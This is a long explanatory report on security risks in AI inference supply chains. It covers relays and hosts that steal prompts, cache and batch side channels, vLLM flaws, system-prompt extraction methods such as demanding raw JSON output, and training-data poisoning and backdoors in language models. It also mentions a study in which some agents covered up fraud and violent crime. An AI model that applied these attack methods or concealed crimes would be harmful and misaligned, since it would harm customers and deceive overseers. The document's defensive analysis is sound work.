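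KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains the method. Each prompt contained web links and AWS keys that appeared nowhere else. The keys opened empty accounts in which Dragos recorded all activity, and there was no legitimate reason to use the keys. When someone tried one, Dragos could identify the prompt that had carried it, the model, the relay and the privacy setting.

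Dragos also mapped the routes. In each request it included a link to an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each relay wraps the next machine's error message in its own, so the layers reveal the chain of relays. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify. Even a specialist may therefore be unable to list everyone who handles a firm's prompts.

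None of the three breached hosts knew about the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the thief took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and a couple of hundred keys along with them. Some of those keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying requests as they entered the host's systems.

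If that is right, the customer's privacy settings could not have helped. Many services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. A thief at the entrance copies the request before the host can discard it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had this setting. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes Moore as saying that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

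Other leaks didn't require a break-in. On one marketplace, where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, some sellers switched on logging and read what customers sent. KBY Technologies reports that someone on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked not to be collected or retained. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

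*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a notice in which the Chinese lab MiniMax says its own security monitoring opened links from some forwarded requests, including some with zero data retention. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, and it found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had obtained prompts or answers.

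The host Together AI blamed a leak of customers' prompts on a mistake by one of its own coding agents. According to Faisal (2026), *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the agent put a credential in a public code repository, and an intruder used it to download prompt samples that the company had kept for testing. The samples contained five of the researchers' planted credentials.

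OpenRouter, a relay that forwards requests to many hosts, responded within days. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the entry points for particular models), some of them as a precaution. It notified the customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It hasn't named the three hosts, and they may not be the three that Dragos found to be breached.

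The Dragos test is strong evidence that outsiders read prompts, but it couldn't show whether anyone rewrote them. It also detected only people who used a secret. A thief who wanted the complaint firm's prompt, or its customers' home addresses, could have copied them without using the keys, so the number of breaches it detected is a minimum.

A stolen prompt can also help someone tamper with the sorter later, because it shows which words lead to the label "safety". The firm could watch for theft by copying Dragos's method on a small scale, sending an invented complaint through each route with a different harmless decoy key in each. Dragos also advises customers to choose their own hosts, check that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces.

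### Signed answers and attested machines

Comparing labels or planting decoys checks only a sample of a firm's traffic, but cryptographic signatures could let the firm check every answer. The provider would sign each answer with a private key that only it holds, and the firm would check the signature with the matching public key. If a relay changed "safety" to "other", the check would fail.

As Wu and colleagues point out, the protection depends on what the provider signs. Suppose it signs the label alone. A relay could save one genuine, signed "other" and return it for every complaint about the heater. The provider should therefore sign the request and the answer together:

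signature = Sign(*k*, *H*(request, model name, answer))

Here *k* is the private key and *H* is a function that reduces the data to a short fingerprint. The firm applies *H* to the request it sent and the answer it received. If the relay changed a single word in either, the check fails. It also fails if an honest relay only reformatted the request, so the parties would need to agree on a standard form.

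A valid signature shows that the provider gave this answer to this request. It doesn't stop the relay from reading both, and it doesn't prove that the provider ran the model it named, because a dishonest provider could sign a false model name.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the customer and the model. Even now, no major provider appears to offer signed answers for ordinary API requests, and a customer can't add signatures without the provider's help.

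Attestation lets a customer check which program handles a request. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. The customer checks the certificate before sending any readable text.

AEGIS, a research system that Wu and colleagues describe, runs a relay's forwarding program in such an environment. The complaint firm could then confirm that the relay was using a program already inspected and found to forward requests unchanged. This protection ends when the request leaves the relay.

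If the host is attested, the relay matters less. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a version in which the prompt stays encrypted until it reaches the host's protected machine, so a relay in between can't read it. The relay could still delay or drop requests, but it couldn't pick out the complaints about heaters by reading them.

Some hosts, including Phala and NEAR AI, already sell this kind of service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the Canadian company Cohere added it in September to a product that gives each customer its own installation. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs the models so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference.

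| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open | Availability in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature on the answer | The provider issued this answer | Whether it answers this request | No major provider appears to offer it |
| Signature on request and answer | The provider gave this answer to this request | Who read them, and which model really ran | No major provider appears to offer it |
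| Attested relay | Which program forwards the request | What happens at the host | Research systems |
| Attested host | Which program reads the request | Flaws in the program or the hardware | Smaller hosts and Cohere; OpenAI is testing it |

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is secure. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the company's models. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. Miller adds that Phala, which runs only attested models, was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed. One removal in three is a high share for attested hosts, which handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, but three hosts are too few to support a general conclusion.

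The hardware has weaknesses too. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack in which someone who controls the server attaches a device to its memory. The few people with that access include the host's staff, who are among those attestation is meant to keep out.

The complaint firm could more simply send its requests straight to the company that runs the model. It would lose any discount the relay offers, but it would no longer need to check the relay. Dragos considers this the option with the least exposure, though a breach at that company could still leak the prompts.

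## Assessing a malicious customer

A firm that sends its requests straight to the provider still shares the provider's computers with customers it knows nothing about. One of them could be the maker of the heater in the invented example, which has reasons to want complaints about smoke misdirected. A malicious customer could damage the provider's servers, read or distort other customers' work, or copy someone else's hidden prompt. It could also deceive the end users of its own service, who may recognise the model's name but can't see its instructions.

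### What an API account allows

*CachePrune* (2026) assumes an attacker with the same privileges as any ordinary user, who has no direct access to the server, the weights or other people's stored data. The attacker can still write both the system prompt and the user's message, decide how many requests to send and when, and open a second account. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an ordinary customer can observe token counts, prices, response times and error messages as well as the answers.

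A frozen model rules out the most lasting damage. If the heater's maker sent a million requests saying that heaters that smoke are harmless, the model's weights would not change. The complaint firm's sorter would work as before, unless the provider later trained a model on its customers' prompts.

To save time and money, a server keeps partial results from one request to use in the next, and it processes requests from many customers together. Both practices can let one customer's request affect another's without changing the model's weights.

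### Reading other customers' prompts through a cache

Before a model answers, it converts every token of the prompt into sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. This takes a lot of computing for a long prompt, and the same opening text always produces the same numbers, so many servers cache them and reuse them when another request begins the same way.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the software finds a match. It cuts the prompt into blocks of equal length and computes a fingerprint for each one:

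*h*₀ = *H*(block 0), and *hⱼ* = *H*(*hⱼ*₋₁, block *j*)

Here *H* is again the hash function that makes the fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on all the text up to that point, so two requests match only up to the first token where they differ. The formula doesn't include the customer's identity, so a request can match text that another customer sent.

When a prompt begins with the same text as a cached one, the answer starts sooner, and an attacker can measure the difference. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests for this effect at 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of them. The researchers compared the second account's response times with those for fresh random prompts. At seven providers, including OpenAI, the difference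 was far too large to be chance, which meant that unrelated customers shared a cache. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them, and OpenAI fixed the affected model before the paper came out.

This method confirms a guess about a prompt, but reading an unknown prompt is much harder. The attacker has to guess one token at a time and test each guess, and one wrong choice makes every later guess wrong. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect a single extra token. Repeating the measurement didn't solve the problem, because the first test puts the attacker's own guess in the cache.

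Timing also works less well on a busy server. OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* describes a test on a single graphics processor of vLLM, free software that many companies use to run language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, response times distinguished cached from uncached text with a score of 0.99 when eight tokens matched, but only 0.571 when one did. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports a score of 0.650 on a live server with other people's traffic. The score fell to 0.531 when extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the probing time. The two tests used different models and machines, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.650 isn't all due to traffic, but Abu Bakar's own comparison still suggests that tests on quiet servers overstate the risk from timing.

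Many attackers no longer need to time responses to detect cached prompts, because providers charge less for cached tokens and often report how many there were. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) used both signals in late 2025 to test OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three kept different accounts' caches separate when contacted directly, but not when the same requests went through the relay OpenRouter. Through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens from the other account every time, and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of requests. OpenRouter was using its own account with each provider, so each provider treated OpenRouter's users as a single customer. The leak disappeared when each user supplied a separate provider key.

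Sun and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in August 2026. In their four-request test, one account sends a long random text, a second account sends the same text, the first repeats it, and the second sends a different text. If only the middle two requests draw on the cache, the second account has read a cache entry created by the first. Among 28 popular model listings on OpenRouter, 12 leaked and one didn't on the route tested. The other 15 were inconclusive or untested. The researchers also ran five open-source relay programs with two customers sharing one provider key, and all five leaked.

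They then recovered a sequence of eight words through a live relay. To separate the victim's traces from their own, they kept a second, nearly identical text that only the attacking account had written to, and compared the reported counts. The experiment took 258 requests, but it was an easy case because the attacker knew that each word was one of four. With 2,048 possibilities per word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. The procedure also needs exact counts, and some routes report cached tokens only in blocks of 128.

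The complaint firm is a fairly poor target. Caches match text from the first token, so an attacker would need the firm's entire system prompt before it could test a guess about a complaint. Sun and colleagues also found that caches ignored matches shorter than a minimum, which was 256 tokens on some routes and 1,024 on others. A 400-word prompt is about 560 tokens, which exceeds the first minimum but not the second. But the firm bought its prompt, so the supplier and any other buyers already have the opening text.

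All the victims in these experiments were the researchers' own accounts. The leaks existed on services that people use every day, but none of the studies reports a real customer's prompt being exposed through one.

The firm can avoid the shared cache by contacting the provider directly or using its own provider key through the relay. A relay could also protect its customers by adding a different secret value to each customer's fingerprints. Sun and colleagues estimate that separating all cached input by customer would raise the cost of input to 2.3–3.1 times the shared price, because users of the same coding agent all send the same long public instructions. Starting the separation after those instructions would add only 1.7% to 2.5%.

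None of the measured providers offers API customers an enforced value of this kind, so a relay would have to give each customer a separate account with the provider. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces, so a relay with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace.

### Changing another customer's answer

The cache could also affect the answers. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (February 2025) described a flaw, CVE-2025-25183, in how vLLM computed its fingerprints. vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, and a change in Python 3.12 made part of the calculation predictable. An attacker who knew a prompt in use could look for a different text with the same fingerprint and send it first. The server would then reuse the numbers stored for the attacker's text when processing the victim's request. At the complaint firm, the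 sorter would in effect be reading someone else's instructions.

The repair makes vLLM start from a new, unpredictable value each time it runs. Two texts can still share a fingerprint by accident, but in OSV's example this happens about once in a trillion requests. The flaw's severity score is only 2.6 out of 10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation that February in its assessment, which is included in *CVE-2025-25183*, MITRE's entry for the flaw in the official list.

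Interference can also happen while the model is running. Graphics processors work most efficiently on several requests at once, so servers group requests into batches. In most designs the requests in a batch don't influence each other, but some mixture-of-experts models are an exception. In these models, each of the affected layers contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some versions limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch:

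capacity = *k* × *C* × *B* × *T* / *n*

Here *k* is the number of experts per token, *C* is a margin the operator sets, *B* is the number of requests, *T* is the number of tokens in each request, and *n* is the number of experts. With eight requests of 12 tokens, two of eight experts per token and a margin of 1.6, each expert accepts at most 38 of the 96 tokens. When an expert is full, later tokens skip it or go to another one.

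Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this limit to change another user's answer. The victim asked the open model Mixtral for the sum of 1 and 1. The researchers searched for filler text that would occupy an expert the victim's request needed, and the most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

The conditions heavily favoured the attacker. The attacker controlled the other seven requests in the batch and always put the victim's last. Mixtral isn't vulnerable by default because it has no capacity limit, so the researchers added one. The attack failed when each expert could accept at least half the batch, and also when the server shuffled the order of the requests. Even before the attack, the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 25.9%.

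In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to reading a victim's text. They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a common English word, using about 100 queries per letter. Their attacker had a copy of the model, arranged the batch and could keep the victim's message in it as long as necessary. They also used only the first two layers of Mixtral and changed its routing method. A customer with an ordinary API account has none of this control. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a more dependable attack, but it requires first tampering with the model's design, which a customer can't do.

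OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (August 2026) reported an ordinary programming error in vLLM, in which a calculation could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. The server could then read the wrong user's data, and one request could receive part or all of the result meant for another request in the same batch. As of the day of publication, MITRE's *CVE-2026-73558* recorded a working demonstration but no attacks.

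The official score covers only the flaw's threat to confidentiality. A leak could reveal a great deal if it exposed a draft contract, but very little if it exposed only a label. For the complaint firm, the greater danger is a wrong label, since a complaint about smoke might receive the result of somebody else's request.

### Attacking the provider's server

Some servers accept a learned prompt as vectors, which the software has to unpack before the model can use them. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a failure at this step in vLLM. One format saves space by listing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. A program should check that every position is valid, but vLLM relied on PyTorch for this step, and PyTorch 2.8.0 had turned the check off by default. A malformed prompt could therefore make the server write to the wrong part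 of its memory.

The most likely result is a crash, which would interrupt service for everyone using that server. The flaw might also have let an attacker run their own code there. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10 and the privileges required as low. Code running on the server could get around the protection that a frozen model provides, because it might be able to read other customers' prompts or alter the weights.

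The first repair was incomplete. As OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) explains, vLLM switched the check on and off for the whole program instead of for each prompt. When several vector prompts arrived together, the server could finish one and turn off the check while it was still unpacking another. This second flaw affected only servers whose operators had enabled vector prompts, and its official score reflects only a limited loss of service.

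| Flaw in vLLM | What the attacker needs | Possible effect | Fixed in version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-25183 | Knowledge of a prompt in use | Another customer's request reuses the wrong stored results | 0.7.2 |
| CVE-2025-46570 | A guess at another customer's prompt | Response times confirm the guess | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2025-62164 | Access to a server that unpacks vector prompts | A crash, and possibly control of the server | 0.11.1 |
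| CVE-2026-73557 | The same access, and several vector prompts sent together | A way around the previous repair | 0.26.0 |
| CVE-2026-73558 | A request in the same batch as the victim's | Part or all of another user's result | 0.27.0 |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation of the crash flaw by 24 November 2025. That was four days after its publication, so it is weak evidence about the following year. On this evidence, researchers have shown that damage to providers is possible, but no attack has been confirmed.

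The complaint firm sends only text, so the provider has no vectors to unpack. But a firm that runs vLLM on its own machines takes over the provider's risks. If it loads a vector prompt from an outside supplier, that supplier could send the malformed file.

### Copying a hidden prompt

Hidden prompts have already leaked from Microsoft's Bing and from GPT-5, according to *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Encryption can't prevent such leaks, because the model has to receive the prompt in readable form with every request.

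Owners often add an instruction not to reveal the prompt. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested such a defence on a client's customer-support assistant before launch. The first 129 of more than 200 attempts asked the assistant disguised questions about itself, and all failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and demanded output in a format that programs use to exchange data, and the second such attempt worked.

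The assistant never leaked its system prompt, but it revealed its internal structure, the commands it sent to other software, the results of its safety checks, and procedures written for support staff. A thief could use these to reconstruct much of the service without the prompt's exact wording. El Yadini concludes that the application should filter the assistant's output, because the instruction in the prompt stopped only questions that looked suspicious.

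Quarkslab ran the original test on a real company's system but published a reconstruction that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model. The reconstruction shows how the leak works but can't show how often it would succeed on other systems.

Poor design can make extraction easier. *Leaking OpenAI's Hidden GPT-5 System Prompt via Context Poisoning* (Gehlot, 2025) describes an online shop that stored the conversation history on the user's side. The tester could add messages to the history and mark them as coming from the system, which gave them higher priority than user messages. The remedy is to keep the history on the shop's server.

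Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* adds that a form field is an output channel, just like a chat window. If an assistant can fill in an email address, the application should reject anything that isn't one. The complaint sorter's software should likewise accept only four labels. Each answer can then carry at most two bits of information, and the person complaining doesn't normally see the label, so buying the prompt from the supplier would be more practical than trying to extract it this way.

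An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. PromptCARE, the earlier watermark, compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, which most finished applications don't show. PromptCOS needs only the text of the answers. The owner adds a few specially chosen tokens to the system prompt and prepares a secret question. An application that uses the prompt should answer the question with a particular phrase, repeated several times because models choose words partly at random and a single copy might come out differently. The owner then checks each stretch of the answer for a close enough match to the expected phrase.

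A thief could try deleting the extra tokens. To discourage this, the method also adjusts a few important tokens in the original prompt so that the prompt works badly without the extra ones. Yang and colleagues tested the method on models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The answers had an average similarity of 99.3% to the expected phrase, and accuracy on the prompt's real task fell by less than 0.6 percentage points.

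These results depend on two assumptions. The owner needs access to the model's weights to choose the tokens, which rules out the hosted model that the complaint firm uses. The thief must also run the prompt nearly unchanged on a similar model. This second assumption is reasonable for a learned prompt, which tends to work badly on other models, but a plain-language prompt would still work after a thorough rewording. PromptCOS would also be useless against a stolen complaint sorter, because the routing software would discard any answer that wasn't a label.

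### Turning a trusted model against end users

A customer can harm its own end users without exploiting a flaw in the server, because it writes the system prompt, which outranks anything an end user types. Suppose the complaint firm adds a chat assistant and tells it that refunds on heaters end after 14 days, although the firm's published terms allow 60. The assistant will probably repeat this to everyone who asks. The firm doesn't need to hide the instruction behind a trigger, as a dishonest supplier would, because nobody at the firm is looking for it.

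Providers' rules forbid this kind of use. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators restrict what the model does, but not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to deceive or manipulate people, including through fraud, scams and impersonation.

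A model can follow such rules only when it detects the deception, and a false refund period looks like any other business information. If the firm told the complaint sorter to label heater fires "other", the model couldn't warn anyone, because its output never reaches the end user.

Some models have complied even when the wrongdoing was obvious. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models on the same scenario, ten times each, in January 2026, and reports that some agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and a single scenario can't show how often a model would help a dishonest company in practice.

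The provider receives both the prompt and the answers, so it could look for deception, but it would also have to know the firm's real refund terms. If the firm has zero data retention, which helps protect its prompts from theft, there may be nothing left to review by the time an end user complains.

Slanted system prompts have reached the public, but the Grok cases involved a provider's own prompt, and the dishonest tax-form assistant was an example built by researchers. These cases don't show how often ordinary API customers deceive their end users, and the victims would have trouble reporting it. Someone who gets the wrong refund period can check it against the published terms, but a person whose complaint goes to the wrong team may never learn that a model read it.

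## Comparing prompt tampering with training-data poisoning

A malicious customer can't change a frozen model's weights, but those weights come from training data that outsiders helped write. If one of them planted a hidden rule about heaters in that data, the complaint firm would get the backdoor along with the model, no matter how carefully it checked its prompt.

In classic data poisoning, a company gathers training text from millions of sources, and almost anybody can add to it by putting something on the web. The attacker controls a tiny share of the text but not how the company trains on it. Training turns all the text into one set of weights, so everyone who uses the model inherits the result. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training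 and hands over a finished model. Guo and Cai's "system prompt poisoning" leaves the training alone, so it fits neither category.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1% of its data would take 260 million tokens of planted text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data.

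Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

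One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The researchers' explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is for a language model to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success, and the rises they saw exceeded 200.

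Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same for agents that use software tools. No agent learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data, and attacks commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

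It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, though, and a saboteur who wants heater complaints labelled "other" needs to teach it a more precise behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could install a complex backdoor in a leading model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant.

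Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted documents presented as fact that some company's systems require a particular command for file paths containing the word "anthropic". That command downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. The victims supply this trigger themselves, as they do with the name of a heater brand.

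With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of triggered requests, and the clean post-training had hardly weakened the backdoor. The smallest agent produced it for 13.1%. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it.

The 92.7% can overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any one of them contained the command. An agent that produced the command on 8% of attempts would score about 93% on this measure. The complaint sorter labels each complaint once, so the firm can't compare this figure with the success rates for tampered prompts.

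The amount of poison was also much larger than in the gibberish experiments. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the data is roughly 500,000 documents. In a test with a rarer trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, in a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on what the model has to learn.

### Getting the documents into the training data

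Anyone can post a comment on a web page, but few comments end up in a language model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for a page picked at random from a large public crawl of the web:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

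Multiplying their measurements gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts automatically. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so they didn't test what share moderators would delete.

Poisoning training data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million captioned pictures, would cost about $60. The list gives the pictures' web addresses rather than the pictures themselves, so an attacker can buy lapsed addresses and put different pictures there.

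Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, which is close to what a heater manufacturer might want. The text shifted the models' preferences, but fine-tuning on clean data removed more of the shift in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviours in models far smaller than today's commercial ones, so neither trend can safely be assumed to hold for commercial models.

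### The two attacks side by side

| | Prompt tampering | Training-data poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker alters | The prompt; the weights stay the same | The training data, and through it the weights |
| When | Any time before the model reads the prompt | Before or during training, often months before anyone uses the model |
| Access needed | The ability to write or replace a particular prompt | The ability to get material into a dataset, for example by posting comments |
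| Cost | A sentence for a plain-language rule; some computing for a learned prompt | About $60 for 0.01% of one picture collection; from 250 to roughly 500,000 documents in the language-model experiments |
| Who is affected | People served by that prompt | Potentially everyone served by the model |
| How long it lasts | Until someone replaces the prompt | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it |
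| What evidence remains | The altered prompt, if someone kept a copy | A few documents among billions, if the developer kept the data |
| How to remove it | Restore a clean prompt | Further training, which may fail, or retraining on clean data |

Data poisoning needs less access than prompt tampering but gives the attacker less control. Someone who posts comments can't tell which of them a developer will collect, or what the model will learn from them, until the model comes out. A dishonest prompt supplier can open an ordinary API account and try the backdoor on the same model the complaint firm uses, adjusting the wording until it works. A saboteur targeting one firm would probably tamper with the prompt.

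Evidence of tampering is also easier to check in a prompt than in training data. The complaint firm's whole system prompt fits on a page, and an employee can compare it with the approved version in seconds, though this won't catch a relay that alters individual requests. To trace a poisoned model, the developer would have to search its training data without knowing the trigger, and the firm doesn't have that data.

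Replacing a tampered prompt takes minutes and affects only the firm's own service. Graf and colleagues note that dealing with poisoned pretraining data may mean retraining the model from scratch. Retraining would also give every customer a different model, and each would have to retest its prompts.

### Counting the wrong answers

A simple calculation gives the size of the harm:

wrong outputs a day = requests × share triggered × attack success rate

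In the earlier example, the trigger was a heater brand mentioned in 1% of complaints. Suppose the saboteur instead picks a single heater model, mentioned in 0.2% of the 10,000 daily complaints. If the backdoor works 95% of the time, the sorter misfiles 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.95 = 19 complaints a day. An untampered prompt with 92% accuracy would misfile one or two of the 20 complaints that mention the model anyway, so the backdoor adds about 17 errors a day.

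Suppose instead that the backdoor is in the model, and that 1,000 firms of the same size use it, sending a total of 10 million requests a day. If every firm received as many complaints about the heater, there would be 19,000 wrong answers a day. But most of them don't sell heaters, and the attacker couldn't fit the backdoor to each firm's task. If the trigger appears in only 0.01% of requests and the backdoor works 50% of the time, the total is 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 500 wrong answers a day. The trigger is 20 times rarer and the backdoor about half as reliable, yet it causes 26 times as many wrong answers as the backdoor in a single firm's prompt.

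The difference grows with time. If the complaint firm discovers the problem after 30 days and changes its prompt, 570 complaints will have been misfiled. A poisoned model that stays in service for 180 days produces 90,000 wrong answers. These figures are invented, and a count doesn't measure how serious each error is. Nineteen misfiled reports of smoking heaters could do more damage than 500 gibberish answers, which people would notice.

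### Defences that don't carry over

A firm that buys a prompt can't screen training data for poison, as a model developer can, because it receives no dataset. A plain-language prompt may have been written without one.

Screening is difficult even for a developer who has the data. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, with no strange strings for a filter to find. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to produce a backdoor alone, yet produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task in the same format. The clean examples show the model how to behave without the trigger, so it learns to associate the backdoor behavior with the trigger. A developer who checks each example separately can therefore underestimate the effect of the whole set.

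Ren and colleagues found that clean examples in a prompt helped counter corrupted ones, since all the examples influence the same answer. In training, however, adding clean text that never contains the trigger is a poor defence because it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means.

Later training on clean data disables some backdoors but not others, so a developer can't assume that the usual final training stages will clean a poisoned model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived the same kind of training. More training wouldn't fix a tampered prompt, because the fault is in the prompt rather than the model.

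The complaint firm can't detect a backdoor in the weights by reading the prompt and comparing it with an approved copy. If it finds that heater complaints aren't reaching the safety team, it can send the same complaints to the same model with a prompt that its own staff wrote. If the complaints then reach the team, the bought prompt probably caused the problem; otherwise, the firm should suspect the model or the route to it.

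### Prompts tuned on poisoned data

Some attacks, such as BadVisualPrompt, poison data but do not change the model's weights. The attacker in BadVisualPrompt is the tuning service itself, but an outsider can mount a similar attack on an honest service.

In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied services in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a system prompt, guided by scores for the answers each version produces. They point out that a vendor might tune its prompts on customers' traffic but, for privacy reasons, not see the individual requests. An attacker could then influence the prompt by sending requests or tampering with the scores.

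The tests used GPT-4.1 and measured the share of harmful test requests the model would carry out. Adding harmful requests to the tuning data lowered the share from 7% to 5%, because the rewriting model made the prompt more cautious. When the attacker controlled the scores, the share rose from 7% to 54%. An attacker without access to the scores could write fake scores into the requests, which raised the share to 30%, or to 18% if only a tenth of the requests were poisoned. Clearly marking where each request began and ended reduced the 30% to 15%.

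These are the highest values over 50 rounds of rewriting, so a vendor that stopped at a different round might get a safer prompt. The attack has no trigger, so an ordinary safety test could reveal it. Anyone who read the tuned prompts would also be suspicious, since one told the model to help "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations".

As in classic poisoning, many people contribute data to one process, and the result affects everyone who receives the prompt. The repair is still easy, but the vendor has to clean its tuning data as well as withdraw the prompt, or the next round of tuning may produce the same fault.

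### Models trained on customers' feedback

A model's weights stay fixed only until its provider trains it again, and some providers train on customer feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) describes how an ordinary user could exploit this. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. After the provider trains on these votes, the false statement becomes more likely to appear in answers to other users.

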